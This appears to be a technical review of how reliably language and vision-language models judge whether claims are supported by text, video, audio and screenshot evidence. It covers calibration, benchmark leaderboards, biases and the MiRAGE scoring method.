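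At temperature 1, ten answers from this judge would give a score with a standard error of about 0.13. With more answers, the score gets closer to the model's own probability, which may be wrong. Later work averages samples to reduce noise in the scores, but averaging doesn't correct an error that every sample shares.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) gives an example of consistent errors. The researchers took 84 false claims about scientific studies from an existing dataset and gave three models each claim with the study it misrepresented. Each model judged every claim three times, answering "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information". With the more detailed of two prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict all three times on every claim, yet it labelled at most 45% of the claims "incorrect". Some of this consistency may come from the low temperature setting (0.1).

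The three kinds of score are not interchangeable. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated written ones, or the reverse. Researchers used to recommend token probabilities for judges, but Hsiao found that on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, written confidence correlates better with human experts' ratings than token probabilities do on criteria the experts disagree about. Those ratings scored summaries for consistency, coherence and relevance, so the correlations don't settle which method gives better probabilities of support.

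### LLM-AggreFact and its leaderboard in November 2026

Much of the evidence on how accurately judges separate supported from unsupported claims comes from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that *MiniCheck* introduced in 2024. The benchmark first combined ten datasets of documents, claims and human labels, including news summaries, meeting summaries, answers from search engines and Wikipedia sentences with their citations. An eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, was added later. The leaderboard averages the balanced accuracy on each dataset, so a dataset with 358 claims counts as much as one with 16,371.

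The best of the original MiniCheck judges has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. To make training data, the researchers had GPT-3.5 break a claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when combined, and it then wrote a document containing all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence of a pair usually makes the claim unsupported, which gives a matching negative example. The researchers also built examples from real documents.

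By November 2026, the top five published systems were "decision models", which answer fixed questions with a probability and don't generate text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a system that combines two decision models with a general-purpose frontier model. It skips the frontier model when both decision models find the claim supported with high confidence. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, on average and on four of the eleven datasets: news summaries (CNN), answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA), answers based on retrieved documents (RAGTruth) and steps in chains of reasoning (REVEAL).

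| System | Average of 11 | CNN | ExpertQA | RAGTruth | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 87.8 | 90.6 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 | 87.3 | 89.6 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 60.6 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 59.9 | 87.0 | 90.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 60.2 | 89.2 | 91.6 |

The order of the systems means little. GauntletScore leads nimble-v4-max by 0.06 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 78.5 to 80.5. The CNN dataset has only 57 unsupported claims, so a different verdict on one of them would change the overall average by 0.08 points, more than GauntletScore's lead. The frontier model alone, with a single instruction, scored 79.6 on a sample of 2,992 claims, against 80.0 for the whole system, a difference also within the noise. A zero-shot judge can therefore be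 about as accurate as the best specialised judges.

The differences between datasets are far larger. Every system in the table scores about 60 on ExpertQA, where guessing would give 50, and about 90 on REVEAL. A judge's average score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on a particular kind of text. The ExpertQA claims may be hard, but wrong and ambiguous labels like those Seo and colleagues found could also lower every system's score.

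### Why the scores are too confident

Balanced accuracy depends only on verdicts, so a judge can score well on it and still give bad probabilities. One well-documented cause is post-training, in which developers train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tests models from five families on the same 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. Each model made 38 to 104 high-confidence errors before post-training and 10 to 35 times as many afterwards. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from about 50 to 1,768. Because the comparison uses the same models before and after, it is good evidence that post-training causes overconfidence. But these models were recalling facts, so the size of the effect on support judgments remains uncertain.

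*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites two possible explanations for overconfidence from earlier work. The reward models used in training often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right, and optimising for human preferences may concentrate probability on one answer at the expense of other possibly correct ones. It is still unclear how much either contributes to a support judge's overconfidence.

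This kind of training widens the gap between the answers' logits. If the gap of 1.4 tripled to 4.2, the score would rise from 0.80 to 0.985. If the gap favoured "no" instead, the score would fall from 0.20 to 0.015. Neither verdict changes at a threshold of 0.5, so a judge can become much more overconfident without accepting more claims.

Written probabilities are also unreliable because models write some numbers disproportionately often. Dai and Wang tested this by changing the scale. With unusual ranges such as 0–73, the models still tended to give round numbers. When the scale started at 60, their ratings stayed clustered near the top. These experiments show that the ratings depend partly on the numerals themselves. Dai and Wang suggest that the models overuse numerals common in their training text, but they didn't test this directly. A scale of 0–20 worked better than 0–100 for every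 model, though the improvement for GPT-5.2 was small.

The numbers also change when the prompt comments on the judge's confidence. Hsiao tested ten commercial models on 2,700 claims from nine of the LLM-AggreFact datasets. With an ordinary prompt, their expected calibration error ranged from 8% to 18%. Telling each judge that it had been consistently overconfident in past evaluations reduced the error by an average of 4.5 percentage points for the older models and 3.6 for the newer ones. The warning contains no information about the claim or the evidence, and the newer models' balanced accuracy didn't change, so at least some of the original error came from how the models reported their confidence.

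### When the verdict doesn't come from the evidence

A judge may have learned in training, rightly or wrongly, that a claim is true or false. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether this learning overrides the evidence. They gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer and added a candidate that matched it, so the task was still only to compare two answers.

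When the reference answers to science questions were replaced with random answers of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. Accuracy fell most on candidate answers that matched the replacement, which the judges often rejected. It hardly changed when the replacement was the answer the judge itself would have given. The judges could therefore grade against a reference, but were much less accurate when it contradicted the answer they would have given.

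This problem is much smaller in some newer models. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same science questions. Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points when it answered directly but 14 in the version that reasons first. Random replacements are an extreme case, since some make no sense as answers. GPT-4o lost only 22 points when the replacements were plausible. In ordinary benchmarks, the more common risk is probably that a judge accepts a true claim that the evidence doesn't support, such as that Harrison was born in Liverpool, and the experiment provides less evidence about that error.

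The claim can also influence the verdict through its wording or general plausibility. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran three judges on LLM-AggreFact with and without the source documents. Balanced accuracy was 0.775 to 0.795 with the documents and 0.565 to 0.587 without them. Chance is 0.5, so the claims alone contain some clues, which could be stylistic or factual. The result doesn't show that judges still rely on these clues when they have the document. Godbole and Jia link errors to word overlap between claim and document, which is more direct evidence that judges rely on surface features.

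Some judges also favour text from particular models. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models respond to 596 prompts and rate all the responses, including their own, and had trained people rate the same responses. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses higher than other models' responses that people had rated equally, and they also favoured models from their own families. Llama 3 8B rated its own responses lower. The statistical analysis is evidence that these older models have this bias, but it doesn't identify the cause. A familiar writing style is one plausible explanation.

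### Sensitivity to wording

Changing the instructions can change a model's verdicts as well as its confidence. When Ghafoor and colleagues replaced a short prompt with detailed fact-checking instructions, the share of false claims that GPT-5 labelled "incorrect" rose from 32.5% to 74.6%, with the full study as evidence in both cases. The effect may be smaller on a support benchmark, because "not enough information" would also count as a correct rejection there.

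Kumar and colleagues separated the effect of the instructions from that of the evidence. They varied four things that a judge could see while it looked for errors in model-written answers. All of the improvement in finding real errors came from the source material. Stating the requirements that the answer had to meet reduced false alarms the most, by about 3.6 per error-free answer.

The answer words can also affect the score. A judge that answers "yes" too often may be inclined to accept claims, but it may also favour the word "yes" or the option listed first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates such effects and warns that a pull towards the word doesn't imply a tendency to agree. One way to distinguish them is to reword the question so that "no" means agreement, as *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) does; if the judge still says "yes" too often,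 it is favouring the word.

### Are model judges lenient?

Researchers often describe model judges as too lenient, and *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides strong evidence for this on one task. Fourteen models judged feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Experts had labelled about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid. The main exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid.

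Overall figures hide this weakness because invalid feedback was rare. A judge that accepts 96% of valid items and rejects only 25% of invalid ones would still judge 91% of the feedback correctly, and it would put the share of valid feedback at 94.4% when the true share is 92.5%. Judging this feedback differs from checking a claim against a document, though, because the judge has to work out what the program does and what the student intended, and no text states the answer. Jain and colleagues leave other domains to future work.

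In several 2026 studies closer to support judging, the judge was stricter than people:

- Two annotators for *Verifiable by Construction* checked 70 medical claims against quotations. They disagreed with the judge, DeepSeek-v4-flash, on 6 and 8 of them, and the judge gave less credit every time.
- In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared legal answers with official ones. It accepted 85% of the answers that people considered correct and rejected 97% of the incorrect ones. It sometimes rejected answers that were accurate but left out details.
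- Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, compared Claude Fable 5.1 with one human annotator on 2,203 claims about neighbourhoods. They disagreed on 330, and the judge gave the more severe label in 65% of these. In 88 cases, the annotator accepted a general statement as following from the supplied data while the judge attributed it to outside knowledge.

Other results are mixed, even within a single study. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator considered supported, apparently because it applied a rule against overstatement more strictly than the annotator did. Measured against a second annotator's labels, GPT-5.2 missed one of 46 unsupported claims and Grok 4.1 Fast missed seven. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4, with three examples in its prompt, rated a student-advice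 chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. Its average rating for whether answers were grounded in the retrieved text was close to the human average (1.67 against 1.63), but its average for correctness was higher (1.44 against 1.24).

The results for Reader A, one of the decision models inside GauntletScore, show how much the material matters. Hobbs and Hinson also scored this model on its own, with the same instruction and a threshold of 0.5 on every dataset. The first two columns of figures are their results, and the others follow from these and the number of claims with each label.

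| Dataset | Supported claims accepted (TPR) | Unsupported claims rejected (TNR) | True support rate | Support rate from Reader A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 97.4% | 36.8% | 89.8% | 93.9% |
| RAGTruth | 92.7% | 78.9% | 92.2% | 87.1% |
| ExpertQA | 70.1% | 51.3% | 80.3% | 65.9% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 78.7% | 83.9% | 24.0% | 31.1% |

On CNN, Reader A seems as lenient as the judges of student feedback. Many of the CNN summaries have only one wrong detail, which is easy to miss when judging a whole summary at once. On FactCheck-GPT, Reader A is better at rejecting unsupported claims than at accepting supported ones.

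The table also shows that a lenient judge doesn't always inflate a benchmark score. On ExpertQA, Reader A wrongly accepts almost half of the unsupported claims. But supported claims are four times as common, and it wrongly rejects so many of them that the reported support rate is 14 points too low. On FactCheck-GPT, the reported rate is too high because three quarters of the claims are unsupported, so Reader A wrongly accepts more claims (about 190) than it wrongly rejects (about 80).

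Model judges tend to accept too many claims when errors are hard to find, because a judge that finds nothing wrong usually accepts. If the prompt requires explicit evidence for details that human annotators would accept without it, they tend to reject too many. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that model judges are lenient. Whether the benchmark score is too high or too low also depends on how many of the claims are actually supported.

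## Why vision-language judges are less reliable on images, audio and video

A judge that checks a claim against a document usually receives every word of the document. With a video, software first cuts the evidence down to a size the model can process, and the judge doesn't receive what was removed. Human annotators watch the whole video with the sound on. Some of the disagreement between model and human verdicts therefore comes from this missing evidence rather than from the model's judgment.

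### How evidence goes missing

Much of what researchers know about video judges comes from WikiVideo, a dataset of videos about elections, disasters and other events. Martin, Kriz and colleagues (2025) split the opening sections of Wikipedia articles into single claims. Expert annotators marked which videos supported each claim, and whether the support came from the sound, on-screen text or the rest of the picture. The dataset covers 52 events with 398 videos, which last 80 seconds on average. An average event has 51 claims. The sound supports about 25 of them, on-screen text supports 28, the rest of the picture supports 18, and about 13 have all three kinds of support.

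A vision-language model receives a video as a series of still images. *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) gave its judges one frame every two seconds, each shrunk to the area of a 256-by-256-pixel square. At these settings, an 80-second video becomes 40 small images, and a full-HD frame loses about 97% of its pixels. A caption that appears for one second can fall between two frames, and a vote count in small print can become unreadable. A judge that can't find a detail should answer "unsupported", so these losses mainly cause false rejections. They can also cause false acceptances if the scene fits the claim but the number that would refute it is too blurred to read.

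Many vision-language models don't take audio as input, so even a perfect judge built on one would reject a claim that only the speech supports. A transcript supplies the words but not other sounds, such as sirens or cheering, and models don't always use transcripts well. WikiVideo added transcripts to a system that writes articles from videos, and the articles became shorter and scored worse. That was a writing task, so the result is only weak evidence about judges.

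A judge can give too much weight to on-screen text. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) gives an example in which a model relies entirely on the text in a video and ignores sound and pictures that also support the claim, so its estimate is too low. An estimate can also be too high, for example if a news banner names a hurricane and the judge accepts a claim about damage that the footage doesn't show. The paper's example doesn't show how common either error is.

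Several videos rarely fit in one prompt. In the WikiVideo experiments, eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each struggled to process a single video of more than five minutes at one frame per second, or two or more videos at one frame every four seconds. Researchers therefore tend to check a claim against one video at a time and accept it if any video supports it. This rule wrongly rejects claims that depend on combining evidence from different videos. If one video shows a spire standing at noon and another shows it gone by evening, neither alone supports the claim that it fell that afternoon.

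The same rule also gives the judge more chances to accept an unsupported claim. A judge that wrongly accepts such a claim 10% of the time when it checks one video would accept it on at least one of eight videos 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸) if its errors on different videos were independent. Errors on the same claim are probably correlated, so the real increase should be smaller.

Even when the relevant frames reach the model, it may describe the scene without recognising the event. Given a clip of the Notre-Dame fire, one model in the WikiVideo experiments wrote about the smoke, the trees and the drama, and called the building "likely Notre-Dame", whereas claims in an encyclopedia article concern dates, causes and consequences. Martin and colleagues also noticed that models often reported "insufficient information" for videos that annotators had already linked to relevant claims. This is another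 source of false rejections.

### Answers without usable evidence

A model rejects a claim for missing evidence only if it notices that the evidence is missing. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026), ten models answered questions when shown the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind or a wrong image of a different kind. When the image was black or wrong, the models gave unsupported answers 45% to 88% of the time.

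The researchers trace this to the training objective. A model that ignores the image pays an average penalty of

H(answer given question) − H(answer given question and image),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The penalty is small if the question already gives the answer away. For a yes/no question whose answer is "yes" 95% of the time, the image can reduce uncertainty by at most 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so training never rewards a model for declining to answer.

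Adding such images to the training data reduced the unsupported answers to between 3% and 18%. But in four training runs of one model, it also made the model decline 3.5% to 25% of questions about valid images. These were open questions, whereas a support judge can always answer "unsupported", so a judge may less often give an answer that the image doesn't support. Still, the experiment shows that a fluent answer is weak evidence that the model used the picture.

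### Judging a video from its transcript

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving a text judge a transcript. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* did this for 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro made while citing YouTube videos. Three judges received a machine-made transcript of each video and its title, description and upload date, but not the video itself. Depending on the subject area, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast found 3.7% to 6.5% of the claims unsupported, and GPT-5.2 found 12.2% to 18.7%.

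The judges mostly rejected claims for different reasons. GPT-5.2 labelled 60% to 66% of its rejections as overstatements, while the other two most often rejected claims for containing a detail absent from the text. All three judges agreed on 87.7% of the claims, but even judges that rejected 5%, 5% and 15% of claims at random would agree on about 77%.

A detail that is absent from a transcript may still be visible on the screen. To test this, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the video as well as the text for 997 claims, about half of which had been judged unsupported from the text alone. With the video, the model accepted 62.6% of the 997. This was a net shift of about 125 claims from unsupported to supported, equal to a quarter of those first rejected.

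This doesn't mean that the audit's error rates are a quarter too high, and they could even be too low. Suppose the net change of 125 came from 140 of the roughly 500 rejected claims becoming supported and 15 of the roughly 500 accepted claims becoming unsupported. In the full data, Gemini 3 Flash accepted about 95% of claims. If claims there changed at the same rates, 1.4% of all claims would become supported and 2.9% would become unsupported, so the overall error rate would rise. The researchers rightly warn against applying the sample's rates to the whole dataset.

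The lack of video also complicates their finding that claims less similar to the transcript were more likely to be unsupported. A claim that only the picture supports will tend to differ from the transcript, and a judge without the picture will reject it. Some of the correlation may therefore arise because the judges did not see the video.

### Turning screenshots into text

A judge can also convert images to text itself before giving a verdict. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. For example, an agent might recommend a compact sofa bed, and the judge has to decide whether screenshots from the agent's session support the recommendation. The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, first lists the text and visual details in the screenshots. It then matches the agent's claims to items on this list and decides whether those items support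 the claims.

The judge agreed with human labels on 91.3% of 126 sessions (kappa 0.86). The table shows how agreement changed when the same model judged those sessions from different inputs.

| Input to the judge | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence extracted as text | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, reduced in size | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight screenshots at a time, plus text read earlier | 70% | 58% | 58% |
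| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

The gain of 17 to 33 points over the reduced screenshots suggests that much of the difficulty is finding evidence in a long series of images. The extraction method also divides the task into steps, so the change of format may not explain the whole improvement.

Converting images to text can also lose details that the judge needs. Most of the remaining disagreements with people were about evidence in tasks that depend on icons, colours, photos or page layout. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the judge's list left out the relevant details, so the later steps couldn't confirm the claim. Another disagreement was about the standard of evidence, with a human annotator and a GPT judge accepting an answer based on search results, while Qwen and Gemini required the city's own alerts page.

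These errors affect how to read the benchmark's results. On English tasks that require visual evidence, Google's agent seemed to succeed 81.8% of the time. The rate fell to 54.5% when success also required seeing the necessary evidence, and to 36.4% when the evidence also had to support the agent's final claims. Three people reviewed all 27 sessions across the benchmark in which the judge found that this agent had succeeded without seeing the required evidence, and all three agreed with the judge on 25. This supports the first drop, but they didn't review the verdicts behind the second.

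### Human probabilities for video claims

Researchers need graded human labels to evaluate a judge's probabilities. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* collected such labels for 2,526 video-claim pairs covering ten WikiVideo events. Four expert annotators watched the videos and rated each claim from 0% to 100%. They also recorded whether the sound, the picture or both had informed their rating. In a pilot, all four rated the same items and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

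Annotators could look up background facts but not the answer. For a video about Hurricane Irma, they could consult a map of the Caribbean but not one that showed the hurricane's path. A rating of 100% meant that the video left no reasonable doubt that the claim was true, and 0% meant that the video contradicted the claim or was unrelated to it. When unsure, annotators were to choose a lower number.

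Ratings collected under these instructions measure support more closely than those of Chen and colleagues, whose crowdworkers rated how likely a statement was to be true. Because the study uses both datasets, the same high score can be right for a text and wrong for a video, even if the evidence is equally suggestive.

The researchers then tested models without labelled examples. The table gives the percentage of correct yes/no verdicts. Clotho is a dataset of short sound recordings. The WikiVideo columns separate claims by the kind of evidence.

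| Model | Parameters | Clotho | WikiVideo, picture | WikiVideo, sound | WikiVideo, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo | 7B | 48.9 | – | 18.7 | – |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7B | 48.7 | – | 34.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32B | – | 22.1 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL | 32B | – | 81.1 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 7B | 50.1 | 50.5 | 66.6 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 12B | 74.3 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 54.0 |

The two models that can take sound and pictures together did worst when they had to use both. All six models are fairly small and open, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best commercial models of late 2026 perform.

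It is unclear how accurately these models judge sound alone. Qwen2-Audio scored 48.7% on Clotho and 34.7% on the sound claims from WikiVideo. Martin and colleagues report 77.9% for the same model on a combination of the two sources, but any average of the two separate scores must lie between them. They left out Clotho's neutral claims, which may explain part of the difference. Until someone explains the rest, neither set of figures is a reliable estimate of accuracy on sound.

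### Why one model scored 22%

Qwen2.5-VL's 22.1% is far below the 50% that random guessing would give on a two-way task. If half the claims are supported, a model that scores this low must be giving the wrong answer systematically. The figure needs an explanation before anyone uses it to measure the model's ability.

Most of the picture claims may be supported, and the model may have almost always answered "no". It would then score about 22% if 22% of the claims were unsupported. The accuracy of the study's own trained judge on picture claims fell steadily as the threshold rose, which hints that most of the claims were supported. If so, a judge that always answered "yes" would score about 78%, and Qwen3-VL's 81.1% would be only about three points better.

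Martin and colleagues report the same 22.1% for Qwen2.5-VL on WikiVideo pictures but describe the data differently, saying that they mixed in unsupported claims until the labels were balanced. A model that always said "no" would then score 50%, so a score of 22% would suggest that the labels were reversed or that the software counted answers in an unexpected format as wrong. The two papers also give different sizes for the model, 7 billion parameters in one and 32 billion in the other.

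The model's numerical ratings seem to contain information missing from its yes/no answers. Their mean squared error against the human probabilities was 0.133. The researchers describe the human ratings as mostly close to 0 or 1. If they were exactly 0 or 1, each model rating on the wrong side of 0.5 would have a squared error of at least 0.25, so an average of 0.133 would mean that at most 53% of the model's ratings were on the wrong side. By comparison, 78% of its yes/no answers were wrong.

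The problem is therefore more likely to be in the models' yes/no answers than in their understanding of the videos. The true positive and true negative rates would show which, but neither paper reports them. Audio Flamingo may have scored 18.7% on sound because it had the opposite problem and nearly always answered "yes". The trained judge's accuracy on sound claims rose with the threshold, which suggests that most of those claims were unsupported, so such a model would score badly.

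### Confident rejections and temperature scaling

Qwen3-VL was the most accurate zero-shot judge of pictures, but its low scores were misleading. The picture claims it scored lowest had an average human rating of about 0.6. Since most human ratings were near 0 or 1, annotators must have considered more than half of these claims supported. A user who rejected every claim with a score near zero would therefore discard many supported claims.

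The model's overall ECE on these claims was 0.115, which limits how often this can happen. If the lowest bin covers scores up to 0.1, its gap from the human average is at least 0.5. That bin can hold at most about 23% of the claims, because a larger share would by itself push the ECE above 0.115.

The next table compares scores across media. Each cell gives the mean squared error, then the ECE, and lower is better for both. The text column uses the sentence pairs from Chen and colleagues.

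| Model | Text | Picture | Sound | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.075 / 0.030 | 0.105 / 0.115 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 0.126 / 0.155 | 0.133 / 0.174 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.114 / 0.142 | 0.142 / 0.162 | 0.143 / 0.142 | 0.152 / 0.185 |
| Audio Flamingo 7B | 0.272 / 0.385 | – | 0.499 / 0.539 | – |

Squared error is higher on video and sound than on text for every model. But the claims and rating instructions also differ between columns, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the medium. Qwen3-VL's very low ECE on text makes the model look better than it is, because it used only a few distinct values and ECE doesn't penalise this.

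The researchers also tried temperature scaling on the zero-shot models and concluded that it changed little. Their evidence for this is weak because they report accuracy after scaling but no squared errors. Temperature scaling only widens or narrows the gap between the logits, so it can't change a verdict at a threshold of 0.5. But Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on pictures fell from 50.5% to 46.2%, and Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 22.1% to 24.0%. Something else must have changed, perhaps because the models generated new answers.

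Temperature scaling is still unlikely to help much here. A score of 0.05 corresponds to a logit gap of −2.94. Dividing the gap by a temperature of 3 gives −0.98, or a score of 0.27, and even a very large temperature can't raise the score above 0.5. If the right value is 0.6, the judge needs an adjustment that can also shift its scores upwards.

### The same problem as an image and as text

Better evidence that the medium matters comes from giving a model the same content in two forms. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* with problems from mathematics, science, games and algorithms. For example, a function could appear as a graph or as an equation. Models answered each problem and stated their confidence. The table shows the ECE for six of the ten models in the main comparison.

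| Model | Problem as image | Problem as text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| InternVL3 78B | 0.412 | 0.198 |
| o1 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| o4-mini | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o3 | 0.037 | 0.081 |

Nine of the ten models were worse calibrated with images. The exception, OpenAI's o3, can work with images during its reasoning, as can o4-mini, which had the second-lowest error with images. Xuan and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning improves calibration, but both models come from one company and differ from the others in many ways, so the comparison can't show whether the reasoning made the difference.

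The study's video results suggest that the errors arose because GPT-4.1's confidence hardly changed as the questions became harder. Models saw 32 evenly spaced frames of a lesson and answered questions about what it showed, what it meant and how to apply it. Over these three kinds of question, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 62.3% to 40.8%, and its ECE rose from 0.225 to 0.342 to 0.549. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or about 97%, 97% and 96%.

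Calibration improved a little when Xuan and colleagues had models describe the image and rate their confidence in the description before solving the problem. The ECE of Qwen2.5-VL 72B with images fell from 0.431 to 0.365, which is still large, and its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.0%. These models are from 2025 and were rating their own answers, so the exact figures may not apply to current support judges. But Riedler and colleagues' comparison of captions and photos, which did involve support judgments, points to the same conclusion.

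### MiRAGE and the scoring of articles written from videos

MiRAGE, the method that Martin and colleagues developed, extends the *FActScore* procedure to articles that cite videos. The judge gives each of an article's *n* claims *c* a support score *s*, which is usually 0 or 1. Two of its measures are

information precision = (1 ÷ n) × Σ s(c, R)

and

citation precision = (1 ÷ n) × Σ s(c, D).

*R* is the set of all relevant sources on the topic, and *D* is the set of sources cited in the sentence containing the claim. Suppose an article makes four claims. If the relevant videos support three of them but the cited videos support only two, information precision is 0.75 and citation precision is 0.50. Because several videos don't fit in one prompt, the judge checks the claim against each video separately, and *s* is the highest score it gives for any video in the set.

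MiRAGE also measures recall. Information recall is the share of claims in a human-written reference that the article contains. Citation recall counts such a claim only if the article cites a source that supports it. MiRAGE can also measure precision against the reference instead of the videos, which takes less computation but penalises true, well-supported claims that the reference omits.

Martin and colleagues first tested how accurately different models judge single claims. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

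| Model | Text | Sound | Picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 7B | 50.9 | 60.0 | – | – |
| Qwen2-Audio 7B | 50.9 | 77.9 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.0 | – | 22.1 | – |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 60.1 | – | 76.3 | – |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 73.3 | – | 79.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 65.3 | 81.9 | 50.5 | 45.2 |

CLUE, a small model trained for this kind of task, did best on sound and picture together, with 70.1%. Surprisingly, both Qwen3.5 models scored higher on pictures than on text. This doesn't show that video is easier, because some of the text labels came from GPT-4o-mini and others were crowdworkers' estimates of likelihood, converted to binary labels at a threshold of 0.5. Also, if most of the picture claims were supported, a score of 79.6% on pictures would be little better than always answering "yes".

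The main test was whether MiRAGE ranks article-writing systems in the same order as people. Kendall's tau measures this as the share of system pairs that the two rankings order the same way, minus the share they order differently. Martin and colleagues multiply it by 100, so 100 means identical rankings and −100 means opposite ones. The table gives the results with Qwen3.5 as the judge.

| Material | MiRAGE measure | Human label | Tau × 100 |
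|---|---|---|---|
| Text reports | Information recall | Whether the report answers set questions | 77.7 |
| Text reports | Citation precision | Whether cited documents support a sentence | 79.2 |
| Video articles | Information precision | Whether the relevant videos support a claim | 73.3 |
| Video articles | Citation precision | Whether the relevant videos support a claim | 26.7 |

A difference in the human labels, rather than a failure to judge video citations, could explain the fall from 79.2 to 26.7. For the video articles, annotators received all the relevant videos on a topic, not just the cited ones. If an article was well supported by those videos but cited the wrong ones, a perfect judge would give it low citation precision while the human label stayed high. The information figures aren't directly comparable either, because 77.7 is for recall and 73.3 is for precision.

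The video ranking also compared only three systems on each of ten topics, all of them versions of one method. One wrote without videos, one received the relevant videos, and one had to find videos itself. Three systems form three pairs per topic, or 30 in total. If there were no ties, a tau of 73.3 means the judge and the annotators agreed on the order of 26 pairs, and 26.7 means they agreed on 19, whereas random rankings would agree on 15 on average.

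For random rankings, tau averaged over ten topics has a standard deviation of about 20. The information result is well above chance, but the citation result could easily be due to chance. The choice of judge also matters a great deal. With CLUE, the two figures fell to 20.0 and −6.7, or 18 and 14 pairs out of 30. The systems may also have been easy to tell apart, since an article written without any videos is likely to contain more unsupported claims. The test doesn't show whether the judge could rank several good systems whose support rates differ by a few points.

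Annotators also checked each article's claims themselves, against a human-written reference article, which removes the model's errors. Their scores correlated with other people's ratings of overall quality at an average tau of 65.7. Martin and colleagues say this supports the method's design, and they describe automatic checking of video as the main bottleneck. But the annotators compared text with text, so the result doesn't measure how much a perfect video judge would help.

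When annotators checked claims against the videos, their scores had a tau of only 11.9 with overall quality, so readers' preferences are apparently a poor measure of how well the videos support an article. A second set of video articles, from a shared task, had human labels only for overall quality. Information precision had a tau of 5.0 with those labels, and citation precision had a tau of −33.1. These results are hard to interpret because even a perfect judge of support might have had a tau near zero.

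## What labelled examples in the prompt change

Most of the judges described so far worked from instructions alone. A user who has some human labels can also put a few labelled examples in the prompt before the claim to be judged, each with its evidence, claim and verdict. This is called few-shot prompting, and it doesn't change the model. In some published tests the examples raised balanced accuracy by as much as 15 points, and in others they made no difference. The results vary so much partly because an example can give a judge several kinds of information.

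### What an example can teach

Suppose a prompt contains the paragraph about George Harrison and the claim that his first solo album came out in November 1968 on Apple Records, labelled "unsupported". The claim is true, so the judge can learn from the example that truth isn't enough. It can also learn how strict to be, because one missing detail, the name of the record company, was enough for rejection. Knowing that this detail is missing helps only with other claims about the same paragraph. The example also shows the exact words to answer with. If most of the examples in the prompt have the same label, the judge may become more likely to give new claims that label too.

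An experiment can separate these effects by changing one thing at a time. Shuffling the labels among the examples removes the criterion but keeps the format and the share of each label. Taking examples from other documents removes the facts about the source. If a written rule works as well as the examples, the examples probably conveyed only the criterion. If the judge's verdicts follow the mix of labels in the prompt, the judge is copying the proportions of those labels.

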